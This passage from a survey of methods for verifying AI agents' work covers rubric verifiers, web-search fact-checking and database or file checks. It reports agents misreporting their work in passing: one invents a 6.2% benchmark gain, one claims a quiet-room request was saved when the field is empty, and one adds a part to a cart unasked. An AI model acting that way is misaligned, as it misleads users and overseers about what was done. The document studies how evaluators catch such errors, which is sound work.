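4. A program keeps the few highest-rated screenshots for each criterion. If two tie, the later one wins, because it is more likely to show the current state.
5. A model examines each of these screenshots and writes down what it shows about the criterion.
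6. The verifier uses this evidence to settle which conditional criteria apply and to correct any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be false.
7. A model scores the whole rubric again. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot counts.
8. A separate pass looks for lasting changes that the user did not ask for.
9. A last call decides whether the task succeeded.

The verifier also lists the agent's errors and the steps where they occurred. In one run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the procedure took 65 model calls, most of them in parallel.

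The two rounds of scoring are meant to expose invented claims. A model that sees the screenshots from the start may use them to fill gaps in the agent's account without noticing that the agent had no basis for what it wrote. A difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning system had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. The verifier caught the discrepancy.

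The evaluator needs a separate pass to look for side effects because a rubric cannot list everything that might go wrong. One user wanted to compare two shops' shipping options for a car part. The agent put the part in the shopping cart, which none of the rubric's criteria covered.

### Good conduct and a good outcome

The rubric produces a process score, which measures how well the agent acted in the circumstances:

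$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} e_k}{\sum_{k \in A} m_k}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply, $e_k$ is the points the agent earned on criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is the most it could have earned. Both sums exclude any criterion whose condition was not met.

Suppose the rubric for the coffee grinder subtask has three criteria. Finding the price on the seller's page is worth 2 points, and saving all three prices in prices.csv is worth 4. The third criterion, also worth 4, applies only if the grinder is out of stock, in which case the agent has to note this in the file. The grinder turns out to be in stock. The agent earns 2 of 2 points for finding the price but only 3 of 4 for the file, because a screenshot shows that it typed 419 instead of 149. The process score is

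$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{2 + 3}{2 + 4} \approx 0.83$$

If the third criterion had counted and earned no points, the score would have been 5/10, or 0.50. Microsoft's team treats a score of 0.8 or more as good process, so the conditional rule changes the result in this case.

The buyer still has a wrong price, so the outcome is a failure. The verifier judges the outcome separately, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. That user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty along with the product.

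Process and outcome differ most clearly when something outside the agent's control stops it. If an agent finds the right product, is blocked by a login wall and reports the problem, it can earn full process points even though the user gets nothing. If it gets the correct result from another permitted source, the outcome is a success. The agent loses process points for a wrong date or a skipped step, because it could have avoided those errors.

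A gate should use the outcome to decide whether the next subtask can start, since a subtask can have a process score of 0.83 and still end with a wrong price. The process score is more useful after a failure, when a high score suggests that the same worker would meet the same obstacle on another attempt. In that case, it may be better to return to the planner or ask a person.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist of subgoals, each written as a plain sentence, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A judge checks the run's log against each sentence separately, repeats the check several times, and takes the majority answer. Progress is the share of sentences met. A designer can also set a stricter standard by requiring all of them before the run counts as a success.

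Success can also depend on how the agent reached its answer. The OSReward annotators failed any answer that the agent had not obtained or verified through its environment, even if the answer was correct. Microsoft's verifier treats a price that appears in no screenshot as fabricated. This is sensible in a live pipeline, where nobody yet knows whether a guess is right, but a benchmark that compares only final answers would count some of these rejections as false rejects.

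### When the rubric is wrong

Microsoft's team attributes roughly half of the verifier's gain in kappa during development to better rubrics, although it calls this evidence anecdotal. Errors in a rubric matter because every later step scores the run against the same criteria.

The most obvious error is a rubric criterion that isn't in the task. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. An early version of the rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. The improved rubric left out these three requirements, and the same run earned 5 of 6 points and passed.

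A verifier can also err by penalising one mistake repeatedly. An agent had to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the member with the longest surname. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points for the wrong choice but not for the lookup, which was reasonable given that choice. The outcome is a failure either way, but if the verifier also penalised steps that followed reasonably from a mistake, the process score would depend on how many criteria happened to come after it.

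A third problem was that when a single call both wrote and scored the rubric, the model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done instead of what the user had asked for. The Universal Verifier therefore writes its rubric before it receives the run.

VeriCUA reverses this order and inspects the recording first. Sun and colleagues argue that an instruction to save a note does not specify where the application keeps its notes or which screen would show that the note was saved. To avoid the bias that Microsoft's team found, VeriCUA requires every mandatory criterion to follow from the instruction, and uses the recording only to interpret the criteria and find evidence. Sun and colleagues did not test VeriCUA against the Universal Verifier, so it is unclear which order works better. The practical difference may be small, because the Universal Verifier corrects its rubric after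 examining the screenshots.

### Agreement with people

To test the verifier, Microsoft's team built CUAVerifierBench, a benchmark of runs with human labels for both process and outcome. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small web agent that Microsoft also developed. In-house experts labelled 140 of them. Outside annotators managed by Browserbase, which employs one of the paper's authors, labelled another 106, with two people on each run. The table shows agreement with the outcome labels.

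| Judge | Model | In-house set: kappa | False accepts | False rejects | Browserbase set: kappa | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
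| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier had the highest kappa and the fewest false accepts on both sets, but it also rejected about a third of the successful runs. In a pipeline, it would accept few bad results but trigger many unnecessary retries.

These results probably overstate how well the verifier agrees with people. The designer used the in-house runs to refine the verifier over 32 experiments, so they are not a fresh test. On the Browserbase set, the annotators first judged each run independently, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their labels. The verifier's kappa was 0.58 against the revised labels but 0.39 against the independent ones, and it rejected 62% of the runs that people had first passed. The annotators' agreement with each other before they saw the verdicts was 0.57, so the paper's conclusion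 that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other does not hold for independent judgments of outcome.

Still, many of the revisions may have been right. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure. One task was to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. An annotator passed the run because the agent had set all the right filters, then learned from the verifier's reasons that a cheaper car was visible in the results. The revised labels are probably more accurate in cases like this, but annotators may also have introduced errors by accepting mistaken reasons from the verifier.

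Running the older judges on GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier, considerably reduced their false accepts but increased their false rejects. Kappa improved only modestly overall, and WebJudge's kappa fell on the in-house set. Microsoft's team concludes that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

The team's tests of the verifier on weaker models support most of that conclusion. On the in-house set, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge on the same model. With o4-mini it reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. But the Universal Verifier still passed 36% of the failed runs when it used GPT-4o. The verifier's structure improved overall agreement on every model, but the very low false accept rate also required a strong model.

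VeriCUA's tests likewise suggest that a better model does not always improve a structured judge. On the hard OSReward runs, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered one older structured judge's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and raised another's by 0.4. VeriCUA's accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

WebJudge's results also depend heavily on the test. With o4-mini, its raw agreement was 64% on the Browserbase set, compared with the 85.7% that Xue and colleagues measured, although both sets use tasks from Online-Mind2Web. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 86.0% agreement on 150 runs for a similar judge built on Qwen3.5-27B. The runs came from different agents, and annotators who had read the Universal Verifier's objections probably applied a stricter standard of success.

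An expert took three weeks to design the Universal Verifier. Microsoft's team gave a coding agent the design principles and the code, but none of the prompts, and asked it to do the same job. In about a day, the agent produced a verifier whose kappa levelled off at about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's. The agent mostly adjusted wording to fix individual cases, while the expert found general rules, such as separating trivial flaws from critical failures.

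### Splitting the verdict into questions

*Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta et al., 2025) applies a similar approach to text logs. A model turns the task into yes-or-no questions, each about a single requirement, and removes any that are redundant or irrelevant. For a programming task, one question might be whether the code replaces missing values with the column's average. The system cuts the agent's log into short pieces, summarises each one, and retrieves the passages relevant to each question.

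Auto-Eval Judge then either answers a question from the log alone or gathers new evidence, depending on the type of question. Reasoning questions can be answered from the log, so they go to a single model call. Factual questions need outside knowledge, and coding questions may require running a program, so both go to a team of agents with a web browser, a file viewer and a terminal.

The reported gains are small. On 42 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, the system gave 26 correct verdicts, compared with 24 for a plain GPT-4o judge. On 38 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, it gave 28, compared with 24. The agent had completed 28 of those 38 tasks, so an evaluator that passed every task would also have given 28 correct verdicts. The plain judge saw only the final output, so the gains could come from the questions, the log, the tools or some combination of them.

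The system made several kinds of mistakes. In one case, it accepted a wrong answer because it relied on the agent's log. In others, it treated a sentence in the agent's plan as proof that the agent had carried out the action. It also invented criteria. When a puzzle cast the agent as a vampire hunter, for example, it checked whether the agent had really travelled to the village and chased the vampire home.

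To avoid confusing plans with actions, VeriCUA labels each piece of evidence by its source. Under its rules, a completion message or a screenshot taken before the action can prompt further inspection but cannot by itself show that a requirement is met.

An evaluator can also divide the work by type of fault. *What is Your Agent’s GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate judges for aspects such as plan quality, adherence to the plan, tool choice and logical consistency. On 59 recorded runs, these judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had labelled, compared with 154 for a single general-purpose judge. The separate judges’ prompts also contained examples from similar runs, which may have helped. The figures measure how well the judges found errors, not how well they decided whether a task was complete, and they do not show how many sound steps the judges wrongly flagged.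 They do suggest that a single judge with a broad prompt misses many errors that are visible in the record.

### What the recording leaves out

Suppose the agent in the grinder subtask types the third price into a spreadsheet but never saves the file. The last screenshot shows three correct prices, so a careful evaluator finds visible support for each, but prices.csv still contains only two. The same can happen when a save fails without a warning.

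VeriCUA makes some of these gaps visible. It examines a recorded run two or three times, going forwards to find evidence of success and backwards to find evidence of failure. It marks a requirement as met only if every completed examination supports it. On 23% of the WebArena runs, the recording left the result undecided, so VeriCUA used the verdict of a single model call made before the detailed inspection. Its final answer for those runs was therefore a pass or a fail even though some requirements remained unknown.

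The missing evidence may still exist elsewhere. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) point out that the proof for one task can be spread across the record and the environment. Their evaluator, SAURON, examines both and checks each claim against its source. It detected 97% of deliberately planted faults and flagged only 2% of clean runs, better than other evaluators that had the full record. When software has lost part of the record, as with the tool calls that never reached the judge's prompt, restoring that part may be enough. But if the recording never showed whether the agent saved prices.csv, the evaluator has to open the file.

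## Checking claims by web search

An evaluator with a search tool can find some of the evidence that a recording leaves out on the public web. For example, the recording may show that an agent read a price on a page, but not whether the page was current or whether other pages gave a different price.

The evaluator first splits the worker's output into single claims, because one sentence can mix true and false ones. "The grinder costs $149 and ships free within two days" contains a price, a shipping fee and a delivery time, and one label for the whole sentence would not show which was wrong. The evaluator then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim about who directed "the film", which nobody can check without knowing which film.

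Next, the evaluator writes search queries, reads the results and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. A claim is undecided if the evidence is missing, too weak or conflicting.

The last step combines the labels into a verdict on the subtask. Passing the work only if every claim is supported becomes very strict for long outputs. Suppose a report makes 20 claims, all true, and the evaluator wrongly rejects 12% of true claims. If its errors are independent, the report passes only 0.88²⁰, or about 8%, of the time. A more practical approach is to decide beforehand which claims are essential to the subtask. If an essential claim is contradicted, the subtask fails. If one is undecided, the evaluator searches further or asks a person. It mentions doubtful minor claims in the feedback.

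Splitting can also introduce errors, for example when a qualification ends up in a different claim from the statement it limits. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whole sentences. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or undecided, the whole sentence gets that label.

### SAFE and its successors

In 2024 Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which later evaluators often use as a baseline. In SAFE, a language model splits a long answer into single facts, makes each one self-contained and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it sends a series of queries to Google, five by default, then decides whether the results support it.

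An earlier method, FActScore, compared each fact with a single Wikipedia page. When checking a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the director's name was on the film's page, not Flaherty's.

Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore and SAFE on 786 facts from model-written biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each fact, and their majority vote was treated as correct. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70.0% of the facts, and SAFE on 84.5%. But SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per biography when the checks ran one after another.

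Zhao's team also tested its own method, BAFE, which checks a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search only if the page does not support the fact. It reached 89.3% agreement in about 7 minutes and cost 7 cents. The team found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and that search snippets (the short extracts shown under each link) left out context. But Wikipedia suits biographies unusually well, and the same design would help much less with facts Wikipedia rarely covers, such as the price of a coffee grinder.

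In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking tool on SAFE. They note that Wei's team found SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert people. Findeis's team and Zhao's team both dropped the relevance check. Zhao's team saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers and cites evidence that the check removes relevant facts.

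Other successors changed how much the evaluator searches. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two of them, VeriScore and FaStFact. VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could verify. FaStFact skips the search when the model is already confident, and otherwise reads passages longer than search snippets. FIRE decides after each search whether to give a verdict or write another query. *EAVer* (2026) trains one model to group related claims and reuse the evidence found for them.

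### Claims in research reports

Most facts in a biography are simple enough to confirm with a single sentence from a web page, but the evidence for one claim in a research agent's long technical report may be spread across a whole paper. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval to evaluate such reports. It reads the report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises each one. It then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if it still doesn't have enough evidence.

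The evaluator was tested on 621 claims from 15 reports, including 120 claims with planted errors. The table compares it with three other evaluators, all running on GPT-4.1. Contradicted and inconclusive claims both count as unsupported. The false accept rates are estimates calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
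|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 20% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | about 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 12% | about 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims together | 77.9% | 12% | about 38% |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so an evaluator that accepted everything would have been slightly more accurate than SAFE or FIRE. SAFE often rejected supported claims because the snippets did not contain the evidence. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team adapted for checking, accepted unsupported claims because it treated pages on the same topic as support.

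DeepFact-Eval outperformed SAFE almost entirely by rejecting fewer supported claims; it accepted about as many unsupported claims as SAFE did. Checking five related claims together cut the cost per claim from $1.16 to $0.30, with what Huang and colleagues describe as a minor loss in accuracy. That loss matters more when the check decides whether a subtask is done, because nearly all the additional errors are unsupported claims being accepted.

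The labels in this test are uncertain. Specialists with doctoral-level training correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers when they worked alone, and 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing evidence from AI agents. Two of the three agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels may favour its way of judging. DeepFact-Eval also did well on two older sets of labels that it did not help create, agreeing with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench.

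*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) checked reports from nine commercial research systems. Its evaluator picks out statements with names, dates or numbers, whether or not the report cites a source, and takes up to 30 turns to search for evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports contained 87 such statements on average, of which the evaluator labelled 67 right, 4 wrong and 16 unknown. An evaluator that required support for every statement would reject nearly all such reports, mostly because of the statements labelled unknown.

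On 80 statements, this evaluator agreed with human experts 73% of the time. An expert helped by GPT-5.2 then re-examined 20 of the disagreements and sided with the evaluator in 14. This suggests that the 73% figure was too low, but the team did not re-examine the statements on which the evaluator and the experts agreed, and both could have been wrong on some of those.

### A tree of checks for every task

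*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 130 tasks that require long web searches, often for information that changes, such as prices. A fixed reference answer would go out of date, but the requirements are known in advance. Each task therefore has its own evaluation program, which breaks the requirements into a tree of small checks. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603.

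The agent has to cite web pages in its answer. One call to o4-mini extracts details such as product names, prices and links. Another checks a single statement, either by reasoning about the answer or by comparing the statement with the text and a screenshot of a cited page. A language model drafted the evaluation programs, and people then corrected them. Writing the tasks and programs took at least 1,000 hours of human work.

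One task asks for a bed frame, desk, chair, floor lamp and two-door wardrobe from IKEA, all white, for a total of $200 to $600. Each check at the bottom of the tree scores 0 or 1, and the scores then move upwards. Some checks are critical, which means that failing one gives its parent a score of zero. If $N(v)$ is the set of non-critical checks directly below node $v$, the node's score is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical child scores below 1} \\ \dfrac{1}{|N(v)|}\displaystyle\sum_{u \in N(v)} s(u) & \text{if all critical children score 1 and } N(v) \text{ is not empty} \\ 1 & \text{if all children are critical and all score 1} \end{cases}$$

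Suppose an agent's furniture list gets these results. Each check is critical to its item, but none of the five items is critical to the task.

| Item | From IKEA? | White? | Price correct? | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed frame | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Desk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wardrobe (also has two doors) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The black desk scores zero although it comes from IKEA and has the right price. If the total is within budget, the task scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.6, even though 14 of the 16 checks on the items passed. The budget is critical to the whole task, so a total of $620 would reduce the score to zero.

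Some checks also depend on earlier ones. If an agent has to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the evaluator doesn't check the address when the paper is wrong.

The benchmark counts a task as successful only if the top node scores 1, which is also the right standard for a gate. The lower nodes give useful feedback by showing the worker which two items to replace.

The tree tests separately whether an answer meets the task's requirements (correctness) and whether a cited page backs it up (source support). If the task asks for a white desk, a black desk with a working link to its product page has source support but is the wrong colour. A white desk with a dead link may meet every requirement, but the answer does not prove it.

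To measure the judge's reliability, a person repeated 720 of its lowest-level checks, covering two answers to each of 15 tasks, and disagreed with it on 35. After discussing these with someone who had helped to develop the judges, Gou and colleagues attributed 27 to human error. Three were mistakes by the judge, and in four the evidence was in a collapsed part of a page that the judge had not loaded. In the last case, two cited pages gave different years. They count seven of the 35 as real errors, for a correctness rate of 99%.

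The raw agreement was 95%, and as in Wang's test, the second review covered only the disagreements. Seven wrong checks could have changed the result for up to seven of the 30 answers. Still, this is very good agreement for such detailed answers. People had corrected every program by hand, so a live pipeline that uses trees written by a model on the spot is unlikely to match it.

### What the page says and what is true

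The *Mind2Web 2* judge requires at least one cited page to support each statement. When two cited pages disagreed about a year, it accepted the answer because one of them supported it. This is a reasonable test of a citation, but it does not show which year was right.

A citation can mislead even when it comes from the most authoritative site. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked a model with web search on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an out-of-date article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

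Conversely, a statement can be true but missing from the cited page. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested citations in reports by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. The paper calls this last measure factual accuracy, although it fails true statements that the cited page doesn't mention and passes false ones that the page repeats.

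Part of the shortfall may come from how the test assigned citations. If a passage had a single link at the end, the software applied the link to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the link may not have been meant to cover. This does not easily explain why the share of supported statements fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

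An evaluator can answer the two questions separately by giving each claim two labels. *CompareDR* (2026) prompts its evaluator for a citation label, based only on the pages that the report cited, and a fact label, which can draw on all the evidence. The fact label matters most when the next subtask will use the claim, but a person who wants to check the work will need both.

Claims without a citation are harder to label. Wang's evaluator searches for evidence itself. *DEER* (2025) looks for a citation earlier in the report that may cover the claim, since writers do not repeat a reference after every sentence. This helps check whether a source supports the claim, but not whether the source is right.

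### The price of the third grinder

In the invented example, a web search can settle only the worker's claim that the grinder costs $149.

Suppose the grinder is a Tarn 40, sold in Tarn's own online shop, and the run takes place on 3 December. The self-contained claim is then "On 3 December 2026, a new Tarn 40 costs $149 in Tarn's shop, before shipping." The evaluator runs two queries, "Tarn 40 grinder price" and "Tarn 40" restricted to the shop's website. It finds the following:

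| Evidence | Price | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A review from March | $129 | The price in March |
| A reseller's page, updated that morning | $139 | The current price from a different seller |
| The search snippet for Tarn's product page | $129 | The price when the search engine last copied the page |
| Tarn's product page, opened by the evaluator | $149 | The current price in Tarn's shop |

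The claim is supported. The March review is outdated, and the reseller's price appears to conflict with the claim but applies to another shop. An evaluator would have answered $129 if it chose the most common price, or $139 if it chose the page with the latest date.

If Tarn's page had failed to load, the claim would be undecided, since none of the other results shows the shop's price on that day. If the page had loaded and shown $159, the claim would be contradicted, but the worker might not have made a mistake, since the page text in its record could show that the price was $149 an hour earlier. The buyer would still need the new price, so the worker should repeat the lookup and update the file.

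The subtask does not pass yet. The evaluator still has to open prices.csv and examine the record for messages.

### Old pages and unread pages

The misleading snippet in this example reflects a common problem. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as football transfers, company results and drug labels. Using its normal web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, answered without opening a page 54% of the time.

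The team then gave seven model configurations the same ten search results for each fact. The models' answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when they opened no page, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so the difference may partly reflect which questions were easy for them.

In one small test, the model gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page among the search results. It opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the page in its prompt, it accepted none. A designer can get some of this benefit by requiring the evaluator to open a page before it gives a verdict. Weaker models may still accept outdated claims after reading the page, as qwen3-8b did for 8 of 49 claims when the page was in its prompt.

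An evaluator that opens the right page may still judge a claim wrongly if other pages disagree. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced the errors of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions whose answers change over time. In the most common type of error, the model found all the information it needed, but conflicting pages led it to the wrong answer. The study tested question answering, but an evaluator has to resolve the same conflicts.

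In one of their examples, the question is who has won the most Grammy awards for Album of the Year. A page from before February 2024 lists two sound engineers tied at four wins. A page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among performing artists. A third, unreliable page repeats the old tie under a 2026 date. The evaluator therefore has to check what each page covers and when its information was true, because choosing the newest page would give a wrong answer.

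Gold answers go out of date in the same way. Hu and colleagues found that 76% of the labelling errors in their collection came from answers that had changed after they were recorded. A search-based evaluator can therefore be right when it disagrees with a benchmark.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose five resellers list the Tarn 40 at $129 because they all use the same old product feed. An evaluator may mistake their listings for five independent pieces of evidence.

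Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured this effect with news reports. They invented false claims about nonexistent people so that the judges could not rely on prior knowledge, and gave the judges the reports directly instead of having them search. Two small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, accepted 21% and 6% of the false claims after seeing one report. After seeing three identical reports from different outlets, they accepted 90% and 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report.

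Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims after one report and 76% after three copies, but the difference was not statistically significant. When a note said that all the reports were reprints of one story, it accepted none. The note had no significant effect on the small models. So a capable judge can discount copies when told about them, but the experiment did not test whether it could detect the copying itself.

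Copies are common in real news. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of 200,000 articles to a near-identical article from another outlet. Their text comparison caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for tracing each source's support for a claim to its origin. Two pages based on the same press release count as one source, while two reporters who gathered information separately at the same event count as two.

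### Finding nothing

A claim can be true even if a search finds no support for it, but some evaluators count unsupported claims as false. BAFE, for example, counts a claim as an error if neither Wikipedia nor its Google search supports it. This is tolerable when checking biographies of well-known people, but risky when checking a small shop's prices.

The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows the label "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence does not mention the subject, the label must be "insufficient". According to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses the two labels and overcounts false claims.

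It also helps to record why the evidence is missing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) distinguishes between a lookup that succeeded but found nothing, a lookup that failed, and a result that is out of date. An empty result can count against a claim if the source should have contained the information. For example, if the Tarn 40 grinder is missing from the shop's complete catalogue, the shop probably does not sell it. Finding no mention of the grinder in a general web search is much weaker evidence.

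Many fact-checking systems are poor at recognising when evidence is insufficient or conflicting. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) reports that in one recent competition no system scored above 0.1 on such claims. A pipeline should therefore not rely only on the model to notice that a page failed to load. The software that fetches the page can record the failure and stop the evaluator from returning a verdict of "contradicted" because of it. The evaluator can then try again instead of sending correct work back to the worker.

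### When worker and evaluator find the same wrong page

An evaluator can repeat the worker's mistake even when no one has planted hostile text in a page. If both search for "Tarn 40 grinder price" and trust the first snippet, the evaluator will confirm $129, and the agreement will look like independent support.

The closest evidence comes from Walters and colleagues, who tested whether the questions GPT-5.6 Luna got wrong in its normal search also led to failures when models worked from the fixed set of results. For seven of nine types of failure, the odds of failure were 1.8 to 6.5 times as high on those questions. The test did not pair a worker with an evaluator, but it suggests that some questions mislead many models, so using a different model as the evaluator removes only part of the risk.

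A designer can also make the evaluator's search differ from the worker's. The evaluator could first receive the claim without the worker's links, write its own queries and check the original source if there is one. It could then open the worker's links to check the citations. Walters and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it offers little protection if the original source is wrong.

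## Checking files, databases and code directly

A web search can confirm that the grinder costs $149, but not that the worker saved the price. To check what the worker changed, the evaluator has to inspect the environment itself by opening a file, querying a database or running a program.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks a support agent to request a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the special-requests field in the database is still empty. One database query would reveal the mistake, but a judge that reads only the reply might pass the run, and the guest would find out at check-in.

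An evaluator that can read the database also needs a definition of the correct state. The empty field counts as a failure only because the guest asked for a quiet room. A fixed program compares the state with an expectation that somebody wrote in advance. It gives the same verdict every time, but it checks only the places its writer thought of. A model with tools decides what to open and how to interpret it.

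### Comparing the end state with the correct one

ThinkingBox is software for testing agents on customer-service and office-support jobs. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used it to build a benchmark of 507 tasks. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same records. A model plays the customer and gives details such as the booking reference only when the agent asks for them. After the conversation, small programs check the final records. If $c_i$ is 1 when check $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, the verdict on a task with $m$ checks is

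$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

so a single failed check fails the run.

In the quiet-room task, one check computes a hash of the final database and compares it with the hash of the correct database, in which the booking contains the request and the support ticket is closed. Any other difference in those records would also change the hash, so the check can catch an unwanted edit to somebody else's booking. The database doesn't record whether the agent warned the guest that quiet rooms are subject to availability, so a model answers that question yes or no. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have checks on the reply.

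Microsoft advises against checking the order of the agent's tool calls. An agent may read the ticket before the booking or skip an unnecessary lookup, and a program that requires one fixed order would reject correct work.

Li's team ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. The best, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its runs but passed all 20 on only 47.5% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of its runs, succeeding at least once on 89.4% of the tasks and every time on 10.9%. They also report that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a successful tool call is weak evidence that the agent finished the job.

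These results suggest that retries could make a mediocre worker much more useful if the evaluator can recognise the successful attempt. But the benchmark resets the records between attempts, which a live service usually can't do. If the worker changes the wrong booking on its first attempt at a live task, it then has to repair that booking as well as change the right one.

### Opening prices.csv

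In the grinder example, suppose that earlier subtasks found prices of $95 for a Brel 2 and $119 for an Osk Mini, and that the evaluator has confirmed $149 for the Tarn 40. Before the subtask started, the pipeline saved a snapshot of the buyer's folder. The evaluator now opens prices.csv in that folder, instead of relying on the worker's printout of it, and runs five checks after each attempt:

| Check | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
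|---|---|---|---|
| The file exists in the buyer's folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has exactly one row for each grinder | No, the Tarn 40 is missing | Yes | Yes |
| Every price is a number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The prices are 95, 119 and 149 | No, one is missing | No, the Tarn 40 is at 419 | Yes |
| No other file in the folder changed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the first attempt, the worker never saved the spreadsheet. On the second, it saved the file with two digits swapped, an error that shows up only in the comparison with the expected prices.

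The evaluator has to get the expected prices from a source other than the file or the worker's reply. Comparing the file with the reply would show only that the two agree, and a worker that misread the page would probably put the same wrong price in both. Requiring exactly one row per grinder matters most after a retry, because the worker may have added new rows instead of replacing the old ones.

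The file claim now passes, which leaves only the claim that the worker contacted no sellers.

When a subtask produces a program, the evaluator can also run it. If the worker misunderstood the job, any tests it wrote may contain the same mistake, so the planner or the evaluator should supply at least some of the tests. The evaluator should run them in a disposable copy of the project, because a faulty program can delete or overwrite files.

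### Rewording tasks so that a program can check them

Exact checks often rejected successful runs in the web benchmarks that Lù and colleagues studied. *WebArena Verified* audits all 812 tasks in one of those benchmarks, WebArena, and presents a repaired version. Its programs compare values by type instead of searching for a piece of text, so formatting differences matter less. For tasks that change something on the website, they check its stored data. In a comparison using one agent, false rejections fell by about 11%.

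The new version has no model judges. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* argues that exact checks give the same result every time, whereas a model's verdict can vary with the prompt or between calls. To make exact checks possible, the developers wrote the required format into the task. For example, an agent that counts a shop's monthly orders has to return a list with a month and a count in each entry.

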